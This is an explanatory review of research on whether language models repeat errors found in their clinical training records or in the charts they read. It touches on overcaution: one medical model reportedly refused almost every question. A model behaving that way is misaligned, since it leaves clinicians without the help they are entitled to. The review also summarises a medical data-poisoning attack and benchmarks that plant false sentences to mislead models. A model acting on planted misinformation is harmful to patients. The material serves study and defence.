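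Text has its own clues to its source, such as headings, templates and abbreviations. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) shows that putting a web address, even an invented one, in front of a prompt can steer what a suitably trained model writes. In a Swiss study, *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned a model on notes from a sleep centre in Bern. It scored 0.92 out of 1 at identifying patients' other illnesses in that centre's notes, and 0.88 on notes from MIMIC. The Bern doctors often listed these illnesses together under risk factors, and the model may have learned to rely on that habit. The drop is modest, and other differences between the hospitals could also explain it.

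### What the two-option example leaves out

Real sentences can continue in more than two ways. If 40% of records have the correct entry and three wrong entries appear in 20% each, greedy decoding still gives the correct entry every time, even though most records are wrong. A misspelling that dictation software produces for everybody is therefore more of a problem than misspellings that vary from typist to typist.

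The example also assumes that the model has seen each situation often enough to learn the shares, which is not true of facts that appear only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a model whose probabilities match its data will invent facts of this kind at a rate close to the fraction that appear exactly once in training, even if every record is correct. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A patient's history contains many such facts, so some of a clinical model's errors do not come from mistakes in the records.

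The probability of each token depends on the tokens the model has already written. Once "basilar" appears in the findings of a report, it becomes more likely in the conclusion, so a single probability does not capture how errors can cluster within a document.

### Learning to add facts that the source lacks

The errors described so far come from wrong entries. Correct entries can also teach a model to make things up, if the person who wrote them knew more than the model can see.

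Radiologists often compare a new scan with an earlier one, which is good practice, and write that a shadow is "unchanged". But many training sets pair each report with only the current image. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that a model trained this way learns to write the comparison without an earlier scan to compare.

The loss function accounts for this. Let *x* be the image, *z* the information that only the radiologist had, and *y* the report. The lowest loss available to a model that sees only *x* comes from averaging over everything that *z* might have been:

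p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Suppose that 60% of the training reports on similar images mention an earlier scan. The model with the lowest training loss gives such a mention a probability of 60%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option, then includes it in every report on such images, even for patients who have never had a scan before. A model that left the comparison out would have a higher loss. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of the reports that a chest X-ray model generated referred to earlier examinations it had not seen.

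Summaries have the same problem. In many studies, the reference text that the model learns to imitate is a summary that a doctor wrote when the patient went home. Some statements in these summaries have no support in the text given to the model. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) do not usually count these as errors by the doctor, since a fact may be in another part of the chart or have changed just before discharge.

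Some of the gap comes from the researchers' choices. Hegselmann and colleagues gave their models only one section of each note, the account of the hospital stay, partly to limit the work of the people checking the summaries. A fact from any other section therefore counted as unsupported. Some of the gap comes from the data itself. MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston dataset, lacks notes from patients' time outside intensive care. According to *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), fewer than 2,000 of MIMIC-III's reference summaries mention only drugs, diagnoses and other items that also appear in the source notes.

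A model learns a general pattern from this, such as that summaries often contain a sentence about transport. It cannot learn from a chart that a patient's daughter will drive her to dialysis if the chart doesn't mention it. Checking the reference summaries for accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the sentences are true of the patients they describe and are false only when the model writes them about somebody else.

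*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested models on short factual questions with no source text. The models were slow to learn fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to them, and as they learned these examples, their tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. Medical summaries are a different task, but they also train a model to state things it has no basis for.

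### What later training can override

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This changes the objective, so the model no longer has to match the frequencies in its original data. Kalai and colleagues report that such training reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In principle it could also remove "basilar ganglia", since a neurologist grading the reports could mark the phrase as wrong.

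Graders cannot do this for errors that look like ordinary facts. In a record, a false penicillin allergy looks the same as a true one, and a normal throat examination that never took place looks the same as one that did. A model can use medical knowledge to infer that most allergy labels are wrong, but not which patients have the wrong ones.

A model may also learn the correct term in one context and fail to use it in another. The general text used to train Gemini almost certainly included "basal ganglia" many times before Google trained it on hospital reports. But a model can name the structure correctly in answer to an anatomy question and still write "basilar" in a radiology report. Training on correct reports is therefore likely to be a better remedy than training on more textbooks.

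*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others, and that mixing in the old material only partly prevented this. Grading can also encourage invention. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests of language models gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. A developer who rewards complete-looking summaries would similarly reinforce a model's habit of filling gaps.

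A model may also have been trained on both an error and its correction without learning which is correct. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested five models on 59 passages of European Union law published with mistakes and later officially corrected. Given both versions, the models picked the corrected one 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. When he added dates and labelled the correction, the four larger models picked it 99% to 100% of the time. Gracia co-founded a company that makes related tools, and an AI model wrote and judged the questions, but neither fact easily explains so large a gap.

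Labels could help during training too, although Gracia did not test this. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions from two named news sources, and the model learned to repeat the source that the rest of its training data agreed with more often. Medical records seldom have such labels. In the chart of the man with the false embolism, the emergency physician's correction was one more line of text, and nothing marked the older entries as wrong.

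## Do models trained on flawed records reproduce the flaws?

In the experiments published so far, models trained on hospital text reproduce flaws that recur in it. In the most informative experiments, researchers train the same model on the original text and on a cleaned version, then compare how often the flaw appears in the two models' output. Most of the flaws studied are statements that were true when a doctor wrote them but that the model had no basis for making. Researchers have probably concentrated on these because they are easier to find than wrong diagnoses. A checker only has to compare the output with the text or image that the model received.

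### Comparisons with scans that the model never saw

A model given a single X-ray may still write a report comparing it with an earlier one. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) attributed this to comparisons in the training reports, and tested the idea by removing them from MIMIC's chest X-ray reports. They did this in two ways. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, rewrote the reports after seeing a few examples, and a smaller biomedical model picked out words to delete. Retraining a report generator called CXR-RePaiR on the edited reports raised its BERTScore, a measure of how closely generated text resembles the reference text, by 2.57 percentage points to 0.2351.

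The CXR-RePaiR result is weak evidence about whether models learn flaws from their training records. The system assembles its reports from existing ones, so deleting a sentence from that collection is enough to keep it out of the output. A similarity score also doesn't measure how many invented comparisons remained.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* describes a stronger test on RadTex, a model that writes its own sentences. At first, 43.0% of RadTex's reports referred to earlier examinations. The researchers then deleted every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar" (which matches both "compared" and "comparison") and retrained the model from scratch. The references fell by 99.8%, which would leave them in fewer than one report in a thousand.

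The deleted sentences compared two X-rays and usually described the new one as well, so RadTex's score for naming the right findings fell by 4.0%. But the part of the model that reads images got slightly better at classifying diseases, scoring 79.3 out of 100, up from 78.7.

The researchers used the same word search to clean the training reports and to count the remaining references to earlier images, so both steps could miss references worded differently. A sample report from the cleaned model describes the outline of the middle of the chest as "stable in appearance", which implies a comparison with an earlier image. The true reduction is therefore probably smaller than 99.8%, though still large.

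*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), a later study, edited the reports more carefully. GPT-4 judged whether none, part or all of each line depended on an earlier examination, then rewrote the partly dependent lines and removed the wholly dependent ones. Some reports lost an entire section because every line in it was a comparison.

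Another remedy is to leave the radiologists' wording alone and give the model the information it lacks. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* describes a test of this on MedGemma-4B, one of Google's openly available medical models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on single X-rays with their reports, and another on the same kind of reports plus the other views, the reason for the scan, the technique and up to two earlier studies where available. They then gave both copies X-rays with none of this extra information and counted how many of the generated reports contained any of 33 words or phrases that suggest a comparison, including "stable" and "unchanged".

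| Part of the report | Reports checked | Trained on single X-rays | Trained with earlier studies and other context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 2,668 | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (the conclusion) | 3,955 | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The copy trained with context learned from comparisons paired with earlier studies, and it made fewer comparisons when it was given no earlier study. Its reports were otherwise about as accurate as the other copy's when neither received context. The remaining comparisons are harder to explain. Some of the training reports mention earlier scans that are missing from the dataset, so even this copy learned from some unsupported comparisons. The count may also be too high, because the researchers relied on the word search alone, and words on the list such as "increased" can describe a single image.

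A larger model does not seem to solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned three medical models with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Without context, the largest produced the least accurate findings and conclusions, and with context it matched or slightly outperformed the others. The three models come from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for these differences. Researchers were still proposing fixes in 2026. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) describes a method that intervenes in the model's internal representations.

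The radiology results show most clearly that a model learns a recurring feature of its training reports and repeats it where it is false. The radiologists had usually seen the earlier scan, so the results do not show a model repeating a radiologist's mistake.

### Doctors' summaries as training examples

Hospital staff write discharge instructions to tell patients in plain language what happened to them and what to do next. Hegselmann and colleagues studied models that draft these instructions from the section of the hospital's notes that describes the stay. Newer models have since replaced the ones in their 2024 study, but it is still the most detailed of its kind.

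Two sixth-year medical students who were already working in a hospital read 100 summaries that doctors in Boston had written. They marked 286 statements that the section describing the patient's hospital stay did not support. Of these, 52 concerned a condition, 34 a drug and 35 a time or duration. None contradicted general medical knowledge, 15 contradicted the section, and the other 271 were absent from it. Hegselmann and colleagues do not regard most of them as errors by the doctors, who could draw on more than that section.

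Even people with medical training find it difficult to judge which statements are unsupported. Working separately, the students agreed on an average of only 1.55 of the 2.86 statements per summary and settled the rest by discussion. Marking the 100 summaries took each of them 30 hours, plus 6 hours to reach agreement.

The team then made a cleaned copy of the 100 summaries by removing or replacing every marked statement. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on the original summaries and separately on the cleaned ones. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 with five example summaries or none, without fine-tuning it. Each version summarised the same 20 hospital stays, and the students marked the results without knowing which model had written them.

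| Model | Doctors' summaries it was given | Unsupported statements in 20 summaries | Per summary | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 52 | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 31 | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | None | 9 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 14 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 8 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

After training on the original summaries, Llama 2 made unsupported statements almost as often as the doctors had. Training on cleaned summaries reduced the number by 40% without making the model leave out more key facts. Most of the reduction came from unsupported conditions, which fell from 16 to 7, and unsupported drug details, which fell from 9 to 1. Contradictions rose from 3 to 4.

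In one example, the researchers invented an account of a hospital stay in which the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug. The model trained on the original summaries added an instruction to increase the dose to 1,000 mg twice a day, although the account mentioned no such change. Hegselmann and colleagues describe this as reasonable advice of a kind often found in such summaries. But a patient who followed it would be changing her dose because other patients had received similar instructions.

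The size of the effect is uncertain with only 20 stays. The number of unsupported statements varied widely between summaries, with standard deviations of 2.39 and 1.99. If the two sets of summaries are treated as independent, the difference of 1.05 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could account for it. A paired comparison might give a firmer answer, since both versions summarised the same stays. For GPT-4, the difference between original and cleaned examples was six statements in total, which Hegselmann and colleagues call marginal. GPT-4 mostly kept its own style whatever examples it received.

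The study also found that word overlap with a reference text, a common way of scoring summaries, can hide the problem. LED, an older model trained on 80,140 of the doctors' summaries, scored highest on this measure (43.82 on the ROUGE-1 scale, compared with 38.26 for GPT-4 without examples). But the students rated GPT-4's summaries higher for accuracy, completeness and readability. A model's word-overlap score rises when it writes what the doctors wrote, including statements it could not have derived from its input.

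### The 2026 repeat with newer models

Hegselmann and colleagues did not test Llama 2 before fine-tuning, so it is unclear from their figures whether training on doctors' summaries made it worse. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the same task, before and after fine-tuning. Clinicians who did not know which version had written each summary counted 29 unsupported or contradicted statements before fine-tuning and 57 after.

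The rise came almost entirely from invented details. Unsupported procedures increased from 2 to 11, drug details from 1 to 8 and conditions from 8 to 15, while contradictions fell from 8 to 7. This resembles the doctors' summaries, in which unsupported additions far outnumbered contradictions. Fine-tuning also made the summaries read better, which would have made the errors harder for patients to notice. On five-point scales, fluency rose from 4.05 to 4.53 and coherence from 3.83 to 4.43, but consistency with the source fell from 4.08 to 3.03.

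Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues do not report how many summaries the clinicians scored, but it was probably 20 for each version of the model. The benchmark contains 20 hospital stays, and the average quality scores all match multiples of one-fortieth after rounding, as they would if two clinicians had each rated 20 summaries. If so, the model made 1.45 such statements per summary before fine-tuning and 2.85 after it, compared with the doctors' rate of 2.86 in the 2024 study. The match is this close partly by luck, since different people did the counting and the patients were different, but a model that copies the frequencies in its training text should produce a similar rate.

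Only counts from the same study can be safely compared. Clinicians in the 2026 study found 36 such statements in summaries by GPT-5, while the older GPT-4 made 9 without examples in the 2024 study. Longer summaries or stricter marking could explain the higher count. The 2026 paper does not report how many doctors' summaries were used for fine-tuning, and it includes no model trained on cleaned summaries.

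The two studies therefore partly complement each other. The newer one found that a model invents more after learning from doctors' summaries, and the older one found that it invents less if the unsupported statements are removed first. Fine-tuning on any set of summaries might have some of this effect, because it teaches a model a set format and level of detail. Nobody has yet compared three versions of the same modern model (not fine-tuned, fine-tuned on the original text and fine-tuned on cleaned text) on a few hundred patients, a test that would settle how much of the increase comes from the references. The team did reduce the count to 15 by training the model to prefer summaries that it had revised with help from an error detector.

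### Spelling mistakes in notes

Models that make predictions rather than write text can also learn from flawed notes. Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, tested whether spelling mistakes make such models less accurate. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using notes from the first 24 hours of 35,774 patients' intensive care stays in the older MIMIC-III dataset. They then used Mixtral, an openly available language model, to misspell words, and removed spaces between words, until 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the words in each note were wrong.

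The models held up well while fewer than about 10% of the words contained errors and became clearly worse above that. The most accurate models used weighted word counts. Some models that relied on a neural network's representation of the text began to decline at lower error rates.

The researchers also used notes from 26 Australian aged care homes, with misspellings such as "overnite" and "appologised". Using Mixtral, they estimated that 7.5% of the words contained errors. They then corrected the notes with Mixtral and retrained models to predict depression and falls. Performance showed no major change, which fits the 10% threshold.

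Both error rates are uncertain because Sarwar and colleagues treated the MIMIC notes as free of errors. They reasoned that developers use the notes widely and that no study had reported textual mistakes in them. But the year before, Hegselmann and colleagues had corrected mistakes in MIMIC summaries when they prepared an improved version of their 100 examples. The notes also come from busy intensive care units, and the Portland audit found about three errors per note in the copied text of such a unit. The true starting rate is therefore above zero, and the 10% figure excludes an unknown number of existing mistakes.

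The estimate for the aged care notes is probably too high. The team checked Mixtral's output by hand on 136 notes and found that it often mistook medical abbreviations for misspellings. It also reported the word "angly" in a note that said "angry".

The definition of an error is also narrow. It covers only misspelt words and missing spaces, so a correctly spelled false diagnosis doesn't count. The added mistakes were mostly random, and they increased the number of distinct words in the MIMIC notes up to tenfold, which means they were spread over many different wrong forms. Such random errors tend to cancel out in training. A misspelling that recurs in the same form would do these models little harm either, since a classifier can learn what "basilar ganglia" implies about a patient's risk as easily as it learns "basal ganglia". The 10% threshold is useful for predicting deaths from messy notes,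 but it doesn't show how many false entries a model can train on before it starts to repeat them.

### False claims in web text

The most direct evidence on false statements comes from web pages, because researchers can search the public collections of text on which some models were trained. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. For each claim, they searched three public collections, Dolma, C4 and RedPajama, for documents that mention both halves of the claim close together. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then sorted up to 100 of these documents by whether they supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. For four of the claims, the table shows how many of the documents that took a side supported the claim.

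| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama | Estimated number of supporting documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets relieve arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% | 330 |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 75% | 56% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% | 46,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% | 330 |

The researchers then questioned a model trained on each collection. None of the three models denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest shares of supporting documents. All of them denied the claim about microchips when asked directly. The Dolma collection contains about as many documents supporting the microchip claim as the magnet claim, but most documents that discuss microchips in vaccines reject the idea. For two of the models, Jia and colleagues found that false answers tracked the share of supporting documents more closely than their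 number. This matches the theory that a model learns how common an entry is among similar texts. It also suggests that adding correct text on a topic can help even when the false text remains.

The form of the question also affected the answers. When Jia and colleagues asked four general models whether there was evidence for a claim, 85% of the answers denied the claim and 10% supported it. When they asked a leading question, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 54% denied the claim and 31% supported it. Models with extra medical training were no better on the direct question, supporting 17% of the claims, and only slightly better on the leading one, supporting 27%.

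The study tested only twelve claims, a single researcher judged the answers, and the models with known training text are small and dated. It also shows only a correlation, because model builders do not randomly choose the balance of opinion on fluoride in their training text. The conference version, *How does my language model understand clinical text?* (2025), describes the same study.

A stronger test is to add false text on purpose. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training collection with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, although they did as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the original text.

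The 0.001% is a share of all the text in a general collection, most of which has nothing to do with any particular medical question, so a small amount of false text can make up a large part of what a model reads on a narrow topic. This may be why the result differs from the image experiments, in which a rare consistent error did little damage. In a hospital's notes, a rare disease or a little-used drug could be such a topic. Of the 4.1 billion words that NYUTron learned from, 0.001% would be about 41,000 words, or roughly a hundred pages. It is unknown whether accidental mistakes in clinical notes would have the same effect, since Alber and colleagues planted theirs deliberately and tested a model trained on general text.

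Other web pages dispute a general claim made on a web page about vaccines, but a patient record makes a claim about one person, and often nothing in the data contradicts it. The findings of Jia and colleagues therefore apply better to general patterns in records, such as a misspelled term or a habit of recording a normal examination, than to a false diagnosis in one person's chart.

Their study does contain a little evidence on records themselves. They tested models on 100 abbreviations from MIMIC notes, some of which are very rare online. For example, "AVSS", which means that the patient has no fever and stable vital signs, appears 10,766 times in MIMIC's discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma use it with that meaning. Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model further pretrained on MIMIC notes, explained 84% of the abbreviations correctly, compared with 61% for the general model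 it started from. Its advantage was greatest for terms that are common in notes and rare elsewhere, so it learned usages from the records that it could hardly have learned from the web. It would have learned a recurring mistake in the notes the same way, though nobody checked whether it did.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments used a model that hospitals relied on for patient care, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether a deployed model repeats errors in the patient records it was trained on. The models trained for the summary and radiology experiments had at most 70 billion parameters, and most learned from one Boston hospital's records. A commercial system may have had further training that removes some errors, or it may have learned from hospitals with different habits.

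The experiments also leave out most of the errors that recur in charts. They cover unsupported comparisons, unsupported additions to summaries and misspelt words, but none compared matched models trained on records with and without false penicillin allergies, examinations that nobody performed or diagnoses added for billing. Such an experiment would be harder because researchers would first have to establish which entries were false, and they could not do that from the text alone. They would need allergy tests for the penicillin entries and, for the examinations, recordings like those from the two hospitals where observers followed emergency physicians.

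The other obstacle is that usually only the developer can search both the training records and the model's output for an error, as in the "basilar ganglia" case. NYUTron's developers can do so, but their model produces risk scores, so any mistakes it learned from the records would appear as wrong probabilities for certain patients and be much harder to trace to a specific entry.

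## What does a model do with an error it reads in a patient's chart?

A model can repeat an error it reads in a patient's chart even if its training data had no errors. One AI tool, for example, kept passing on a wrong pathology result. General assistants probably now pick up errors more often from charts they read than from training, because their developers seldom train them on hospital records, while hospitals increasingly give them charts to read. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes assistants built into record systems that find and combine information from a patient's notes. The nine models tested often left out relevant facts but rarely invented any. When a model invents less, a larger share of its false statements must come from the chart.

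Developers reduce fabrication by telling a model to stick to the record. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test in which models search a patient's record, place orders and write notes, instructs them to retrieve the patient's data first and base their clinical reasoning on it. This gives no protection against errors in the record itself, so a summary can match the chart and still be false about the patient.

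### A planted diagnosis in 300 charts

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) measured how often a model passes on a possible diagnosis that the rest of the chart does not support. They call such an entry a diagnostic overcall, and they expect AI documentation tools to produce some. In their example, a doctor writes that a cancer is unlikely to have come back, and mentions it only because the patient keeps asking. An AI tool could take this to mean that the doctors are actively considering a recurrence.

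The experiment used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, one per patient, all with a main diagnosis involving the circulation, the lungs or an infection. For each patient, the researchers chose a condition that appeared in neither the diagnosis codes nor the text of the chart. To make the control version, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, reworded one paragraph from a doctor's or nurse's note while keeping its meaning. It then added the condition to the reworded paragraph as possible, suspected or not yet excluded, so the two versions of the chart differed only by that short addition.

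Another model read all the notes from the stay and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. Liu and colleagues counted the condition as carried over if it appeared in the summary of the altered chart but not in the summary of the control. The main model, Google's open Gemma-4-26B, carried it over in 24.6% of cases where the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% where it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant.

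| Model writing the summary | Related condition carried over | Unrelated condition carried over | Rated accuracy on the original charts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B (main model) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

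The two models that wrote the most accurate summaries of the original charts also carried over the most planted conditions, and the least accurate model carried over the fewest. A model that covers a chart more thoroughly may also pick up more of its errors. Six models, three of them from one family, are too few to be sure.

The models stated the planted condition as certain in at most 0.6% of cases and otherwise kept it as a possibility. They were instructed to write only from the notes and to preserve the notes' degree of certainty, so a model that repeated "possible pneumonia" was following its instructions. The harm would come later, when a doctor who has only the discharge summary has to decide whether to investigate.

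The length of the planted text also seems to matter. When Nemotron wrote the additions instead of Qwen, the main model carried over only 10.2% of related conditions and 8.3% of unrelated ones into the summary. Nemotron typically added five or six words, while Qwen added 16. Among additions of 7 to 12 words, the main model carried over conditions about equally often whichever model wrote them (13.5% and 14.3%), although these groups were small.

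Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues compared the summaries of altered and control charts on five measures, including word overlap with the doctor's own summary and ratings by another model. Two of the 70 comparisons showed a detectable change, both drops of less than 0.3 percentage points in word overlap. One extra phrase hardly affects the average score of a long summary, so a hospital that tracked only such scores would miss this kind of error.

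### What the clinician thought of the planted diagnoses

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries from the main model without knowing which summary came from the altered chart. The clinician agreed with the automatic evaluator on 22 pairs. But the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 planted conditions to be overcalls, meaning open possibilities that the chart did not support, and considered most of the other ten reasonable for that patient.

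This is probably because of how the team chose the conditions. They checked that a condition was absent by searching the chart for its official code title and a list of synonyms, so they could miss one that a doctor had recorded under another name. Some of the 24.6% is therefore likely to be harmless repetition of conditions the patients may have had. The planted text also used the official code title about 95% of the time, which is not how clinicians usually write.

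The main model carried over 7 of the 14 genuine overcalls and 3 of the other ten. These rates don't apply to charts in general, because the team had picked the 24 pairs so that the evaluator had counted half as carried over. Still, the results don't suggest that a model is more likely to drop a condition because the chart doesn't support it. The clinician thought 5 of the 7 carried-over overcalls would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

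### Adding machine-written summaries to the chart

In a separate experiment on the same patients, Liu and colleagues inserted Qwen's summaries of earlier notes into the chart instead of planting errors. The summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the chart's text. Three comparison charts received text of similar length in the same places: one had passages copied from earlier human notes, one had template text with no facts about the patient, and one had the copied passages reworded by Qwen.

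The added summaries made the final hospital-course section slightly worse. When they made up half of the chart, the main model's rated accuracy was 0.47 points lower on the five-point scale than with copied passages, and 0.43 lower than with template text. When they made up a quarter of the chart, word overlap with the doctor's version fell by 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points. This drop is about half as much as one model's summaries vary from run to run, so it is too small to notice in a single patient, but it occurred in all seven models tested.

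Rewording the copied passages made no difference, so the harm came from the summaries' content, not their machine-written style. With the summaries in the chart, the main model wrote longer sections with more claims that were absent from the doctor's version, but the share of claims that contradicted the doctor hardly changed. Some of the extra claims may have been correct but unimportant, since doctors leave out many true facts.

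The inserted notes summarised only the original human notes, so the experiment covers a single round of machine writing. MIMIC-III also predates AI documentation tools. Real charts now contain AI text that clinicians have read and edited to varying degrees, which could make the effect smaller or larger.

### False advice in a discharge note

The planted conditions were about individual patients, and a model cannot determine from general medical knowledge whether a particular man might have pneumonia. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested false statements that medical knowledge can expose, and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the paper, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of the real MIMIC discharge notes used in the test. The researchers also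 used 140 health myths from online forums and some invented cases, and asked 20 models to identify any incorrect or fabricated information. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives the number of invented cases as 300 but mentions only nine models.

One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, overall, the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of the discharge-note tests and 8.9% of the forum tests. Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai, one of the senior researchers, concludes that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

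The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% may overstate the effect of clinical wording, because the notes and the forum posts contained different false claims. Models do better on claims that most of their training text rejects. Many web pages debunk popular health myths, but few discuss claims like the one in the notes about cold milk for a bleeding gullet. Tests in which the researchers kept the claim the same and changed how they introduced it are better evidence about wording. Models were more likely to accept a claim when the researchers added that a senior clinician had confirmed it. When they added instead that many people believed it, acceptance fell from nearly a third of all tests to about an eighth.

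Training on medical text did not make models safer. Some medical models performed poorly, and one accepted no false claims only because it refused to answer almost everything. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o was the most robust overall. It accepted 10.6% of the false statements and recognised 89.7% of the faulty arguments added to them.

### Misleading context in medical questions

Exam questions allow a stricter test because each has a known answer. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions to support a wrong answer. The average accuracy of 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. With the false sentence added, the models gave wrong answers to 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly.

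Models abandoned 69.5% of their correct answers when the sentence attributed the claim to an official source, such as a guideline or a discharge note, 65.2% when it named no source, and 18.5% when it attributed the claim to the patient. Resisting patients' claims is useful if a patient has misread a website, but sometimes the patient is right and the chart is wrong. The man whose record wrongly listed a pulmonary embolism told the emergency physician that he had never had one. A model that discounts what patients report could discount that too, although Zhou and colleagues tested only false claims by patients.

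Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, found a similar deference in conversation. After seven models had given a diagnosis, the researchers told them that someone else favoured a different, wrong one. Every model was less accurate when the advice came from experienced clinicians than when it came from neighbours without medical training, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. On one set of 600 exam cases, the gap was 20 to 38 points for the four medical models and 5 to 15 for the three general ones. Training on text that clinicians wrote may teach a model to defer to clinicians, though the medical and general models also differ in other ways.

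The number of people who support an answer also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy returned to 70.5% when the prompt included a true sentence for the right answer alongside false ones for all the others. Fang and colleagues described panels of five clinicians to models and found that the models did better as more of the five backed the correct diagnosis, even when the majority stayed the same. But in a chart, several notes with the same diagnosis may be copies of a single entry, and a model that counted them as separate opinions would be too confident. None of these experiments tested for this, and Liu and colleagues planted each condition in only one place.

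*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of false sentence on 8,627 of Zhou's questions. One kind gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. The bare assertion misled models more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer in 21% of cases after the invented evidence and in 49% after the assertion. For a small open reasoning model from DeepSeek, the figures were 63% and 73%. An old diagnosis in a list of past conditions is closer to a bare assertion, because it gives a conclusion without the findings behind it.

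The models also rarely mentioned the false sentence in their answers. On a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's answers did not mention it 87% of the time, so a doctor reading them would not learn that it was in the chart. Reasoning models mentioned it far more often in the working they write before answering. When another model read this working in full, with guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of the misled answers from one open model and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones. When it read only the answers, it caught at most 32% of the misled ones from any model. Developers of commercial models generally withhold the full working, so hospitals that use those models would be able to check only the answers.

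These tests are more controlled than reading a real chart. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that their false sentence always appeared in the same place, after a multiple-choice question, whereas a false entry in a chart may be buried among hundreds of notes.

### Do newer models challenge the chart more often?

Newer and larger models are better at rejecting false medical claims, but more reasoning does not reliably help. Zhou and colleagues tested four commercial models at two levels of reasoning effort and counted how many of their correct answers became wrong when one false sentence was added.

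| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Extra reasoning made the GPT and Claude models slightly harder to mislead, but it made both Gemini models easier to mislead. A warning that the added context might be false cut the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points. Web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much more, lowering the share of its correct answers that the false sentence overturned from 81.5% to 16.1% on a set of very hard questions. But web search can't verify a patient's history, such as whether he had a blood clot ten years ago.

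Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims in the Mount Sinai tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

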